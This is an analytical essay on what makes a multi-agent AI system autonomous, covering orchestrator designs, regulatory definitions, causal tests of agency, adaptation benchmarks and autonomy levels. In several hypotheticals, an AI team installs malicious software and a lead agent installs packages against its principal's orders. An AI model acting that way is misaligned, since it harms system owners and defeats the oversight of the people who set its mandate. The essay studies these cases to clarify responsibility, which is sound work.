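# When a multi-agent AI system counts as acting autonomously

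## The question and the systems it concerns

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI models, or several running copies of the same model, work on a task together. Each running copy, or instance, has its own instructions and receives its own share of the material. Some of these systems are simple. For example, three instances might answer the same question and a short program count the answers. In other systems, one instance divides up the task, starts other instances to do the parts, reads their results and decides what happens next. Systems range from two or three instances to very many.

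An agent is a system that acts toward some objective using information about its surroundings. Functional agency is a stricter notion that also requires the system to model the outcomes of its actions and adapt when the same actions start to lead to different outcomes. A subagent is a model instance that works on part of a task within a larger system. The lead agent, or orchestrator, is the instance that assigns work to subagents and uses their results.

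Suppose a team of this sort installs malicious software on a company's servers. Did it act autonomously? A manager might say yes, because no employee chose any of the steps. An engineer who has read the logs might say that the lead agent acted and the subagents were its instruments. A lawyer might instead point to the developer who wrote the instructions and granted the access. The three could agree about every event in the log and still disagree about what "it" refers to and how strict the standard for "autonomously" should be.

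The word "autonomously" covers at least three properties. Operational independence is running without human involvement, regardless of who set the goal or who can stop the run. Autonomy in means is choosing how to reach a goal that someone else has set. Autonomy in ends is setting or revising one's own goals. A nightly backup script has only operational independence, so we learn rather little about a system from knowing that nobody was watching it.

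### Four ways to check a software package

Four imaginary systems do the same job and differ only in structure. The job is to decide whether a software package, a bundle of code that somebody else wrote, is safe to install.

The fixed vote has three permanent checkers, each a model instance that reads the package and answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the majority answer is the verdict. The fixed team with a lead has the same three checkers, but they send written reports to a fourth model, which weighs the reports and gives the verdict. The scripted spawner is an ordinary program that always starts one checker for every file in the package and then counts votes. The deciding lead is a model that chooses whether to create any checkers, which ones to create, and what to do with their reports.

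These systems differ in how their structure is set up and how their outputs are combined. In a fixed structure, the designers choose the parts, the links between them and the rule for combining outputs before the task, and these stay the same during it. (In the fixed team, the rule is that the lead makes the final decision.) In a created structure, the system itself sets up the parts and links during the task. Aggregation combines outputs by a set rule, such as a majority vote. Integration combines them by judging their content, with the power to reject a report, query it or have the work done again.

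| | Aggregation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | Fixed vote | Fixed team with a lead |
| Created structure | Scripted spawner | Deciding lead |

Creating parts and integrating are separate abilities, though people tend to picture them as one because the systems that attract attention do both. The fixed team with a lead integrates without creating parts, and the scripted spawner does the reverse.

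For example, suppose a package contains thirty-nine harmless files and an installation script that copies passwords to an outside server. Two checkers overlook the script and the third catches it. In the fixed vote, the package passes two to one, because the third checker's report counts as one vote however precise it is. In the fixed team, the lead can notice that the dissenting report cites a particular line of code while the other two never mention the script. The lead can then send those two checkers back to look, or refuse the package.

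The scripted spawner does worst. Thirty-nine checkers correctly find their own file clean, one correctly finds its file dangerous, and the package passes by thirty-nine to one, though no checker made a mistake. The designer could fix this by letting one "unsafe" vote block the installation, but then one false alarm would block it too. That rule, like the original one, would be set before the package arrived.

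The lead agent that decides which checkers to create might start one for the installation script, read its report, start another to trace the server's address, and assign none to the documentation. It might also glance at the list of files, wrongly judge the package harmless, and create no checkers. It would still have had more freedom than the others, so autonomy and reliability need to be assessed separately.

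The two systems in the bottom row of the table differ in two ways. The deciding lead chooses which parts to create, while the scripted spawner follows a formula. The deciding lead also judges the reports, while the scripted spawner only counts them. If the deciding lead seems more autonomous, this comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. A scripted spawner that gave its forty reports to a model to weigh would be a useful intermediate case.

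### Static and dynamic designs

Engineers made a similar distinction between fixed and changing structure well before language models. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, describes a multi-agent system as one whose agents interact with and through their environment. It says the agents may either organise themselves or belong to a predefined organisation.

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025), a telecommunications paper, gives a more exact treatment. It sets out a general design for agents that would take over running and repairing networks from human operators. It starts from controllers, which are systems that interact continuously with their surroundings in a closed loop to maintain some desired property. A controller can be static if its designers can work out every possible interaction in advance, as they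 can for lifts, thermostats and flight controllers. Nobody can do this in practice for chess, so a chess program has to be a dynamic controller, which uses a predictive model of the possible moves and replies to compute what to do as the opponent plays.

Sifakis and colleagues also write that large autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings must be able to reconfigure themselves by creating or deleting agents and possibly by changing their architecture. This requirement is separate from dynamic control. The chess program, for example, behaves dynamically even though its parts never change.

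The scripted spawner is the reverse case. Its parts change with every package, but its method of creating them is static, because one line of code determines how many checkers each package gets. The checkers' reports are not fixed in this way, since the checkers are models. The lead in the fixed team behaves dynamically, but the team's structure doesn't change. Only the deciding lead both behaves dynamically and directs changes to the structure.

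The same design also shows how a system can generate goals without having autonomy in ends. When the network begins to fail a condition it ought to meet, for instance because equipment is ageing, one module registers a need and looks up stored goals that might satisfy it. Another module checks which goals are feasible, compares their costs and benefits, and passes on the best one for action. Sifakis and colleagues reasonably call this proactive behaviour and speak of new goals. But the goals come from a repository and serve a purpose set by the builders, so this is autonomy in means, in the terms used above.

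### The dispute over the European definitions

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and objected to how nearly all of them describe "agentic AI", the current label for AI that carries out tasks through many steps of its own. One of their criticisms is that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, define agentic AI as a multi-agent system.

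Osmond and Jego regard this as a category error. They hold that a loop and access to tools make a system agentic. In the loop, a program runs the model, reads the model's output as a command, carries out the command, feeds the result back to the model and repeats until a stopping condition holds. Even a single model in such a loop is highly agentic if it has permission to change a live database.

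The charge mostly holds against the EDPS. The relevant chapter of its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) first defines agentic AI as systems that act autonomously, with limited human interaction, to fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks. This definition doesn't depend on the number of agents. A paragraph later, the chapter reserves the term for systems that coordinate multiple agents, and calls a single system that uses tools to reach simple goals an "AI agent". The EDPS later writes that most practical applications "cannot be considered Agentic AI" because they are individual agents and work under significant human oversight. Only the oversight concerns operational independence, and it would be a sensible reason by itself.

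The EDPS also gives the example of a medical diagnosis system with four agents. The first analyses images and the second retrieves patient records. The third combines their findings, asks for more tests and suggests diagnoses, while the fourth coordinates the others and handles errors. This resembles the fixed team with a lead, except that the third agent integrates the findings and the fourth manages the team. The example does not require the system to create any of its parts. The EDPS also says that agentic AI can range from needing some user input to being fully autonomous, which suggests that the number of agents does not determine the degree of autonomy.

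The charge is weaker against the Commission. Osmond and Jego quote a report that calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask", and they attribute it to the Commission. But the notice announcing that report on a Commission website, the European Commission's *Agentic AI* (2026), names the Stepup Startups Consortium as the publisher. The Commission's guidance on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, reports this usage without adopting it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that "agentic AI" is "sometimes used" in the multi-agent sense and that the term's relation to "AI agent" is still evolving.

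*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act has no legal definition of "agent". The Act regulates AI systems, which it defines in part as machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. They tie it to a system's ability to interact with its environment, and expressly not to a choice of technique or model architecture. A system that needs a person to type in the input still qualifies if it then produces an output that no person exactly specified.

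This definition sets a very low threshold for operational independence, and all four package checkers meet it. The vote-counting code alone would not be an AI system, because the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but the models inside the checkers bring the whole system within the definition. The legal test therefore treats the fixed vote and the deciding lead alike. That may suit a law that has to cover both, but it does not help distinguish them.

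The multi-agent usage also appears outside the EU. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, explains that "agentic AI" generally refers to multiple coordinated agents. The post draws on the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper that collects the features most often cited in existing definitions and so partly records common usage. Other European bodies use different definitions. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, applies "AI agent" to anything from a single system to a multi-agent one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, without specifying how many parts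 it has.

Reserving a word for systems with many agents is harmless unless a reader infers that a system with one agent must be less autonomous, or that a system with forty must be more so.

### Why the number of parts does not settle it

A system can be autonomous without having many parts. A single model might work through the forty files, decide which to check again, run the suspicious script in a sealed test environment, and change its plan when the script contacts a server. That model would have considerable autonomy in means without creating or coordinating any other agents.

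Having many parts is also not enough to make a system autonomous. Osmond and Jego point out that a set of models passing messages to one another, without tools or a repeated loop of action, may have very little agency in the world. Similarly, the fixed-vote system could have three hundred checkers instead of three and still have no way to question a report or depart from the majority. More parts can even mean tighter control. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, says that splitting work among specialised agents that check one another can make the process more controllable and transparent than giving a single agent full responsibility.

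The number of agents also depends partly on how the developer chooses to divide the work. A developer can have one instance check three files in turn, or start three instances of the same model with the same instructions and give each one file. If the files are unrelated, the verdicts may well be the same either way. It would be odd if the second arrangement were more autonomous just because it used more instances.

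People probably still associate multiple agents with autonomy because definitions list them together with other features. The account on the OECD's site, for example, also mentions breaking down tasks, working over extended periods and needing little human supervision. Those features bear on autonomy, but a single agent can have all of them.

Under Osmond and Jego's own test, a loop with access to tools shows that something in the system can act and how much damage it could do, but not whether the actor is the whole system or one part of it. If each of the scripted spawner's checkers had its own loop and its own tools, the system would contain forty small agents by this test, plus a vote count, but it would still be unclear whether the whole system is also an agent.

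Osmond and Jego also dispute New Zealand's government guidance, which describes agentic AI as "designing its workflow". They argue that a model only generates a probable sequence of text, which fixed code written by people then turns into commands. If this objection succeeded, it would erase the distinction between the scripted spawner and the deciding lead. It describes the machinery accurately, and it applies to the deciding lead, whose new checkers exist only because fixed code responds to its requests. But the two systems still differ in what determines which checkers get started. The scripted spawner's checkers depend only on the number of files, so it would start forty for forty files and four thousand for four thousand. Which checkers the deciding lead starts depends on what the model has read so far, including reports from checkers it started earlier.

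## Functional agency and how to test for it

Functional agency requires more than a loop and a set of tools, which show only that something in a system can act. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for it. The system must generate actions toward an objective, using information from its surroundings. It must have an outcome model, which is a representation of how actions relate to outcomes. When that relation changes, it must also adapt its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

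Together these conditions amount to autonomy in means, not autonomy in ends.

Each condition can be met at different levels. Action generation, for example, can be reactive, stateful or epistemic. A reactive system acts directly on what it currently observes. A stateful system also keeps a summary of its situation, as a self-driving car does when it steers using an estimate of its position and speed. An epistemic system draws on flexible, abstract knowledge to act, and people are the main example.

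The grades of outcome model come from computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Association is knowing which things tend to occur together, for instance that packages with long installation scripts are often malicious. Intervention is knowing what would happen if one took an action, such as running the script. Counterfactual knowledge is knowing what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether last week's breach would have occurred if someone had blocked the package.

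Adaptation can be contextual, parametric or reflective. Contextual adaptation adjusts behaviour to the circumstances and leaves the underlying rule alone. Parametric adaptation updates the numbers in the rule that links situations to actions. Reflective adaptation reconsiders the strategy itself, as when a person gives up trial and error and starts reasoning from rules. Miehling and colleagues graded five examples:

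| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Self-driving car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Language model (early 2025) | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Person | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

The thermostat generates actions toward an objective, since it reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. But it has no representation of what heating does to a room. Its designers built it knowing that heaters warm rooms. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room instead. On a cold evening, the thermostat would switch the heater on and leave it on as the room got colder, because it has no way to use the falling readings as evidence that its action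 is making things worse.

The scheme is less exact than the table suggests. The three conditions seem to set a threshold, but Miehling and colleagues also call functional agency a spectrum, and they give no rule for combining the grades. The scheme can show that a thermostat falls short, but it can't always rank two systems that are strong on different conditions.

### The causal test, step by step

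The definition grew out of an earlier one by Kenton and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule linking what a system observes to what it does. They aim to separate systems that act for a reason from things that produce a good result by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would be the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

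Their test turns this idea into a series of experiments. The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a sensible mouse goes right.

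1. Choose the variables. Here they are the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, and the position affects the cheese.
2. Give each variable a mechanism, which is a second variable describing how the first one comes about. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. For the position it is the chance of slipping, and for the cheese outcome it is where the cheese is likely to be.
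3. Change one mechanism, hold everything else fixed, and see what responds. If the cheese moves to the left square with probability 0.9, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, going right pays only 0.30 and the mouse starts going left. The experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Ice that usually sends the mouse the wrong way also changes the decision rule, so the slipping mechanism gets an arrow too.
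4. Separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse stops responding to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effect to cut off, so the response to the cheese mechanism counts as a response to something valued for itself. That response must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, which confirms that the mouse was adapting because of what its choice brings about.
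5. Read off the agent. A variable whose mechanism responds in this way is a decision, and the variable it responds to is the goal, or utility. Decisions and utilities joined by these arrows belong to one agent.

In symbols, step 3 adds an arrow from W to V if P(V | do(W = w, Y = y)) differs from P(V | do(W = w′, Y = y)) for some values of w, w′ and y. Y stands for all the other variables, including the mechanisms, and "do" means that the experimenter sets a value instead of observing it.

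Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct result under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally and that they can find out about the changes. The second assumption is reasonable because a mouse could not adapt to the cheese being moved if it had no way to detect the move.

Another assumption causes errors when agents share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a human and a robot with the same goal, it wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. It could make the same mistake with three checkers that all aim for the same correct verdict. The test can therefore locate decisions in a multi-agent system, but it is unreliable for counting the agents that make them.

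### Does the system adapt, or do its makers?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its creation process is. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Changing the environment during training leads to a different policy, but after training the policy is frozen. If someone then swapped the left and right buttons, the system would keep pressing the old one. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

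The scripted spawner, the program that starts one checker per file and counts the votes, is a similar case. A designer who learned that one dangerous file in forty can get through would replace the counting rule, but the program itself would keep using it, so the adaptation belongs to the designer and the program together. If the deciding lead changed its approach halfway through a package after reading a surprising report, the adaptation would have happened inside the system. A practical way to tell the two apart is to change something when the designers are not there to intervene and see whether the system adapts.

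### Language models since early 2025

Language models are a harder case because developers usually freeze their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before anyone uses them. The low rating in the table also reflected doubts about their causal reasoning. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4's 2023 score of 62% on CLadder, a set of yes/no causal questions built on Pearl's hierarchy. Guessing would score about 50%.

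That part of the rating is now out of date. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 94.7% of newly generated CLadder questions overall and at least 88% of each question type. The slightly older GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% overall but only 58.6% on one type, compared with 94.5% for GPT-5.5.

Yu and Zhou give a reason for some caution. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders without changing each question's causal structure. A model reasoning purely from structure should do equally well on both versions. On questions about interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across five small models and 6.7 points across nine larger ones. But the larger models had to answer without any intermediate reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that work through a problem first.

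Counterfactuals have been harder. The tests in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) pair each counterfactual question about a piece of code with an interventional version that reveals the hidden variable. Reasoning models such as o4-mini answered nearly all of the interventional questions correctly but less than half of the counterfactual ones. On the long, open-ended scenarios in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best score, 64.6. Newer models have appeared since and can probably do at least this well. Even these scores put language models at the intervention grade and partway into the counterfactual one.

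Answering questions about causes differs from adapting to a change. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation more directly, on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. They took a successful run, found an assumption it relied on, and broke that assumption without telling the model. For example, a folder the model would normally write to might become read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. This comes close to the experiment that the causal definition requires, because the same commands now have different effects.

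On one set of 140 tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the tasks were altered. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and Mistral-Large-3 from 64.5% to 23.6%. Runs rarely succeeded by bypassing the change, so the lower figures show roughly how often the models adapted successfully. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it helped build the altered tasks, and Singh and colleagues kept only those it had solved at least once.

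The models sometimes failed to notice the change, and sometimes noticed it without revising their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When Singh and colleagues told the models exactly what had changed, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average, perhaps because they no longer had to diagnose the change themselves. Announcing the change brings the test closer to the causal definition, which concerns only what a system would do once it was aware of the change.

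A language model can adapt even when its weights are frozen. Its next action depends on everything it has read during the task, so it can produce a new strategy when the evidence changes. Miehling and colleagues would call this contextual adaptation because the weights stay the same. But dropping a failed strategy, working out why it failed and trying another looks much like their reflective grade, so their three grades of adaptation may not form a single ranking.

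Outcome models can also improve during use. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes agents that performed better after learning how a particular environment behaved. The gains were smaller on simple websites that worked as common sense suggests.

A model's developers still affect how well it adapts. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, its success on altered tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the training tasks were altered ones, it reached 29.5%. Much of the ability to adapt therefore came from training, but the model used it on tasks it had never seen, after training had stopped.

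### A fixed vote that adapts

Adaptation can also be very simple. Take the fixed vote, and suppose that each of its three checkers is right 80% of the time and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the vote is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose a faulty update leaves one checker right only 20% of the time. The majority is right if both good checkers are right, or if one of them is right and the faulty checker happens to be right as well:

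0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.064 = 0.704

At 70.4%, the panel does worse than one good checker alone. Its performance won't improve until someone repairs it, because the code counts every vote equally. The fixed vote fails the adaptation condition for much the same reason as the thermostat does.

Suppose the designer had added a short program that records how often each checker is right. Once it finds that a checker is wrong four times out of five, it reverses that checker's vote before counting. The reversed votes are right 80% of the time, so the majority is again right 89.6% of the time. If the program instead ignored the faulty checker and tossed a coin whenever the other two disagreed, the system would be right only 80% of the time.

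Inversion is a special case of adaptive weighting. If safe and unsafe packages are equally common, and each checker is equally accurate on both, the best weight for a checker with accuracy p is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)). This weight is positive at 80% accuracy, zero at 50%, and negative at 20%, where it has the same magnitude as at 80%.

The program could detect a single faulty checker by measuring how often the checkers agree, since two good checkers agree 68% of the time, while a good one and a faulty one agree only 32% of the time. But agreement doesn't show which checkers are right. If two checkers failed together, they would agree with each other 68% of the time, and the program would mistake the remaining good checker for the faulty one and invert its answers. The majority would then be right only 10.4% of the time. To avoid this, the program needs information about outcomes,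 such as later reports of which packages turned out to be malicious.

With that information, the reweighted vote meets all three conditions to a modest degree. Its record of past results makes it stateful. Its outcome model is little more than a correlation between each checker's votes and what later happened. Its adaptation is parametric, like that of the robotic gripper, which Miehling and colleagues describe as adjusting its policy when part of the gripper responds less well to commands.

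The system does all of this without creating a subagent. Its parts and links never change, and the designer chose the rule "weight each checker by its record" before the first package arrived. The system also doesn't judge the content of a report, so this is still aggregation. Functional agency therefore doesn't require a system to make its own structure.

This agency is narrow, however. If the installer began to treat "safe" as an order to block the package, the program would keep improving the accuracy of the verdicts even though they now had the opposite effect. The designer also had to foresee that checkers might go bad, though not which one would or when. The figures depend on the checkers making mistakes independently. Three copies of one model would probably share many errors, so a vote among them would improve accuracy less.

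### Can a whole have more agency than its parts?

Miehling and colleagues hold that a system can have a high level of functional agency even when its components are much simpler. The reweighted vote is a small example, at least if its checkers are simple classifiers. No checker tracks its own reliability, and the weighting program can't read a package. Only the whole system both turns information about packages into verdicts and corrects itself when the verdicts are wrong.

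A better example is the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. A critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and an actor uses those estimates to pick an action. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's score is Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action A. The critic's score is −(R − Q(A))², where R is the actual reward, so the critic scores highest when its estimate is accurate.

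The actor and critic together pursue an objective that neither has by itself. Neither gets a higher score simply because the real reward is high, but the combination selects actions that bring high reward. If the environment changes, the critic's estimates change and the actor's choices follow.

More ambitiously, Miehling and colleagues suggest that agents might acquire causal reasoning by acting, predicting the result and reducing their errors, and that they could become better at detecting their own mistakes by telling one another how confident they are. The evidence comes mostly from research on human development and the brain, so these are still hypotheses about AI systems. Miehling and colleagues add that none of this happens automatically and that designers would have to make it possible.

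The parts of a system can also have more functional agency than the whole. In the ordinary fixed vote, each checker might be a capable model that changes its approach when it meets something odd, while the program counting the votes doesn't respond to any of this. For the whole system to have functional agency, information about outcomes has to reach something that can change how the system acts, so combining agents isn't enough.

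### Agency and the choice of frame

The actor-critic system also raises a problem, because the number of agents in it depends on which variables the graph includes. With all the variables included, the causal test yields two agents. Kenton and colleagues give a coarser graph that leaves some variables out, and it contains only one agent, which tries to influence the reward. They regard both graphs as accurate.

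Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They say any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices by the observer: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

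They argue for each choice separately. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on the activity. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone can't rule such goals out. A fixed rule that assigns an action to every situation looks adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but rigid if we notice that the same input always brings the same output. One could make either case about a language model with frozen weights.

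Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. They give the example of a graph that contains a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. In this graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the goal if the correctness of the reading is left out instead.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that an earlier procedure for identifying agents can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that works in ordinary causal graphs. Modelers therefore no longer have to decide whether to include mechanism variables, but they still have to choose the other variables.

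The objection is sound, but we can still compare systems once we fix a frame of reference, just as we can say which of two cars is faster once we measure both against the road. Suppose we draw the boundary around the three checkers and the code that combines their votes. We take correct verdicts as the goal, and we count as adaptation any change in how votes become verdicts after a checker's reliability changes. In this frame, only the reweighted vote adapts. If we widen the boundary to include an engineer who repairs faulty checkers, the ordinary vote adapts too. The two results are consistent as long as we say which boundary each one uses.

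Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. Someone who wants to know how the checkers will behave overnight, when nobody is at work, should leave the engineer outside the boundary.

Comparing a whole system with its parts needs more care, because we have to move the boundary while leaving the other choices unchanged. In an actor-critic system, the actor responds very well to new advice from the critic, but it doesn't adapt to the environment if the critic's estimates stay fixed. To show that the whole system has more agency than the actor, we have to judge both by the same goal, such as high reward.

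### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, raise a more basic objection. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than a property a system has. The attribution depends on the observer and the social setting. They tie agency to accountability, which includes being open to praise or blame and having to give reasons on demand. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the agency of AI models is increasing.

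They point to an experiment in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not, and to languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can give clues about whom a speaker treats as an agent. They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s, and only one included any element of accountability. They see a motive for leaving it out, since a company may find it easier to shift blame onto its product if it persuades the public that the product is an agent.

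Their own account allows more measurement than this suggests. They follow the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman in dividing agency into accountability and flexibility. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Enfield treats flexibility as a capacity that can belong to an individual or be spread across several people and machines. Functional agency overlaps heavily with flexibility.

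A vote with one faulty checker is right 70.4% of the time whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 on the altered tasks doesn't depend on what observers call the models either. Researchers can measure such differences even if "agency" is a contentious name for them.

Accountability is a separate question, and Timaite and Castelle's position on it is well supported. Suppose a team of models installs malicious software, and the logs show that the lead agent changed its plan after its first attempt failed. That would be good evidence of functional agency in the lead, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer or the company that deployed the team should answer for the damage. Neither could escape blame just by pointing to the logs.

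## Stronger kinds of autonomy: independence, authority and goals of one's own

A system with functional agency is autonomous in how it pursues a goal, but someone else may still have set that goal, be watching each step, and be able to stop the work. Stricter accounts of autonomy add requirements that differ from one account to another, so a system can reach the top of one scale and not qualify as autonomous on another.

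### How much the user has to do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement. It grades agents by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
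| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions | Helps on request, and may suggest actions but waits for approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time | Does its own share in parallel |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take control | Leads the planning and the work |
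| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off on consequential actions | Does everything else |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles alone |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The levels are finer gradations of operational independence. Even a level 5 agent is carrying out the user's request, so a high level is not evidence that an agent sets its own goals.

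The user can also be another AI, because the essay counts whoever makes the initial request as the user. A lead agent that makes the decisions could be at level 5 in relation to the company that runs it, while its checkers are at level 3 in relation to the lead, which comments on their work and asks for changes. A checker's autonomy therefore depends on whose involvement we are counting. The mix of levels also matters, because a team of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign tasks, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug it.

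The test that the essay proposes doesn't quite fit its definition, which leaves out ability. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. An agent that runs entirely alone but is bad at its job would therefore fail the first round and get a lower level.

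### Who keeps authority over the system

A company that never looks at the logs may still have the right to tell the deciding lead to stop checking packages. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) treats that kind of right as decisive.

Ferreira first asks whether a system is an agent at all. However capable it is, a system counts as an agent only if it has standing intentions, perceives its situation, appraises what matters in that situation, selects among permitted behaviours, and revises in response to feedback, each at least in part.

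Ferreira then asks whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The principal creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. An agent is delegated while a mandate is in force, and autonomous only if there is none.

By this rule, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if nobody touches the controls on the way. A game-playing program that trains against itself is autonomous because it acts for no principal, even though its programmers gave it its goal. The power to switch a system off doesn't make someone its principal. Ferreira assigns that power to the owner, who may not be the principal, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer who holds the mandate.

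The rule also applies to subagents. An agent can't grant a subagent more authority than it has itself, so creating subagents doesn't add this kind of autonomy. If the company lets the deciding lead inspect packages but not install them, the checkers that the lead creates may not install anything either, however many there are.

Some of the consequences are odd. If the company gave up its authority and kept only the off-switch, the deciding lead would become autonomous with no change to its code. If the lead installed packages against orders, it would still be a delegated agent, one that had violated its authority, though many people would start calling it autonomous at that point. Both results make sense for deciding who should answer for the system's behaviour, since Ferreira makes the principal answerable while a mandate is in force and the owner responsible otherwise, but they are much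 less useful for predicting what the system will do.

### Norms that come from the system itself

Mandates and off-switches are facts about the people around a system. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), look at how the system itself is organised. They set three conditions for being an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the line for it.
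- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms or goals that arise from itself.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Gas in a container fails the individuality condition because the container sets the gas's boundaries. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person but serve no norm of theirs, so they aren't actions. A kitten whose mother pulls it close gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the source of the interaction.

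Asymmetry is the hardest of the conditions to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining the source as whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is still acting. They also consider looking for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But apart from a split second at the start, someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way. Their own proposal uses three equations:

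dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how each affects the other. The first two equations treat the system and its surroundings alike. The third adds that, for some period T, the system itself changes some of those conditions, labelled p. In the diver's case, muscles end the contact with solid ground, and gravity then causes the fall.

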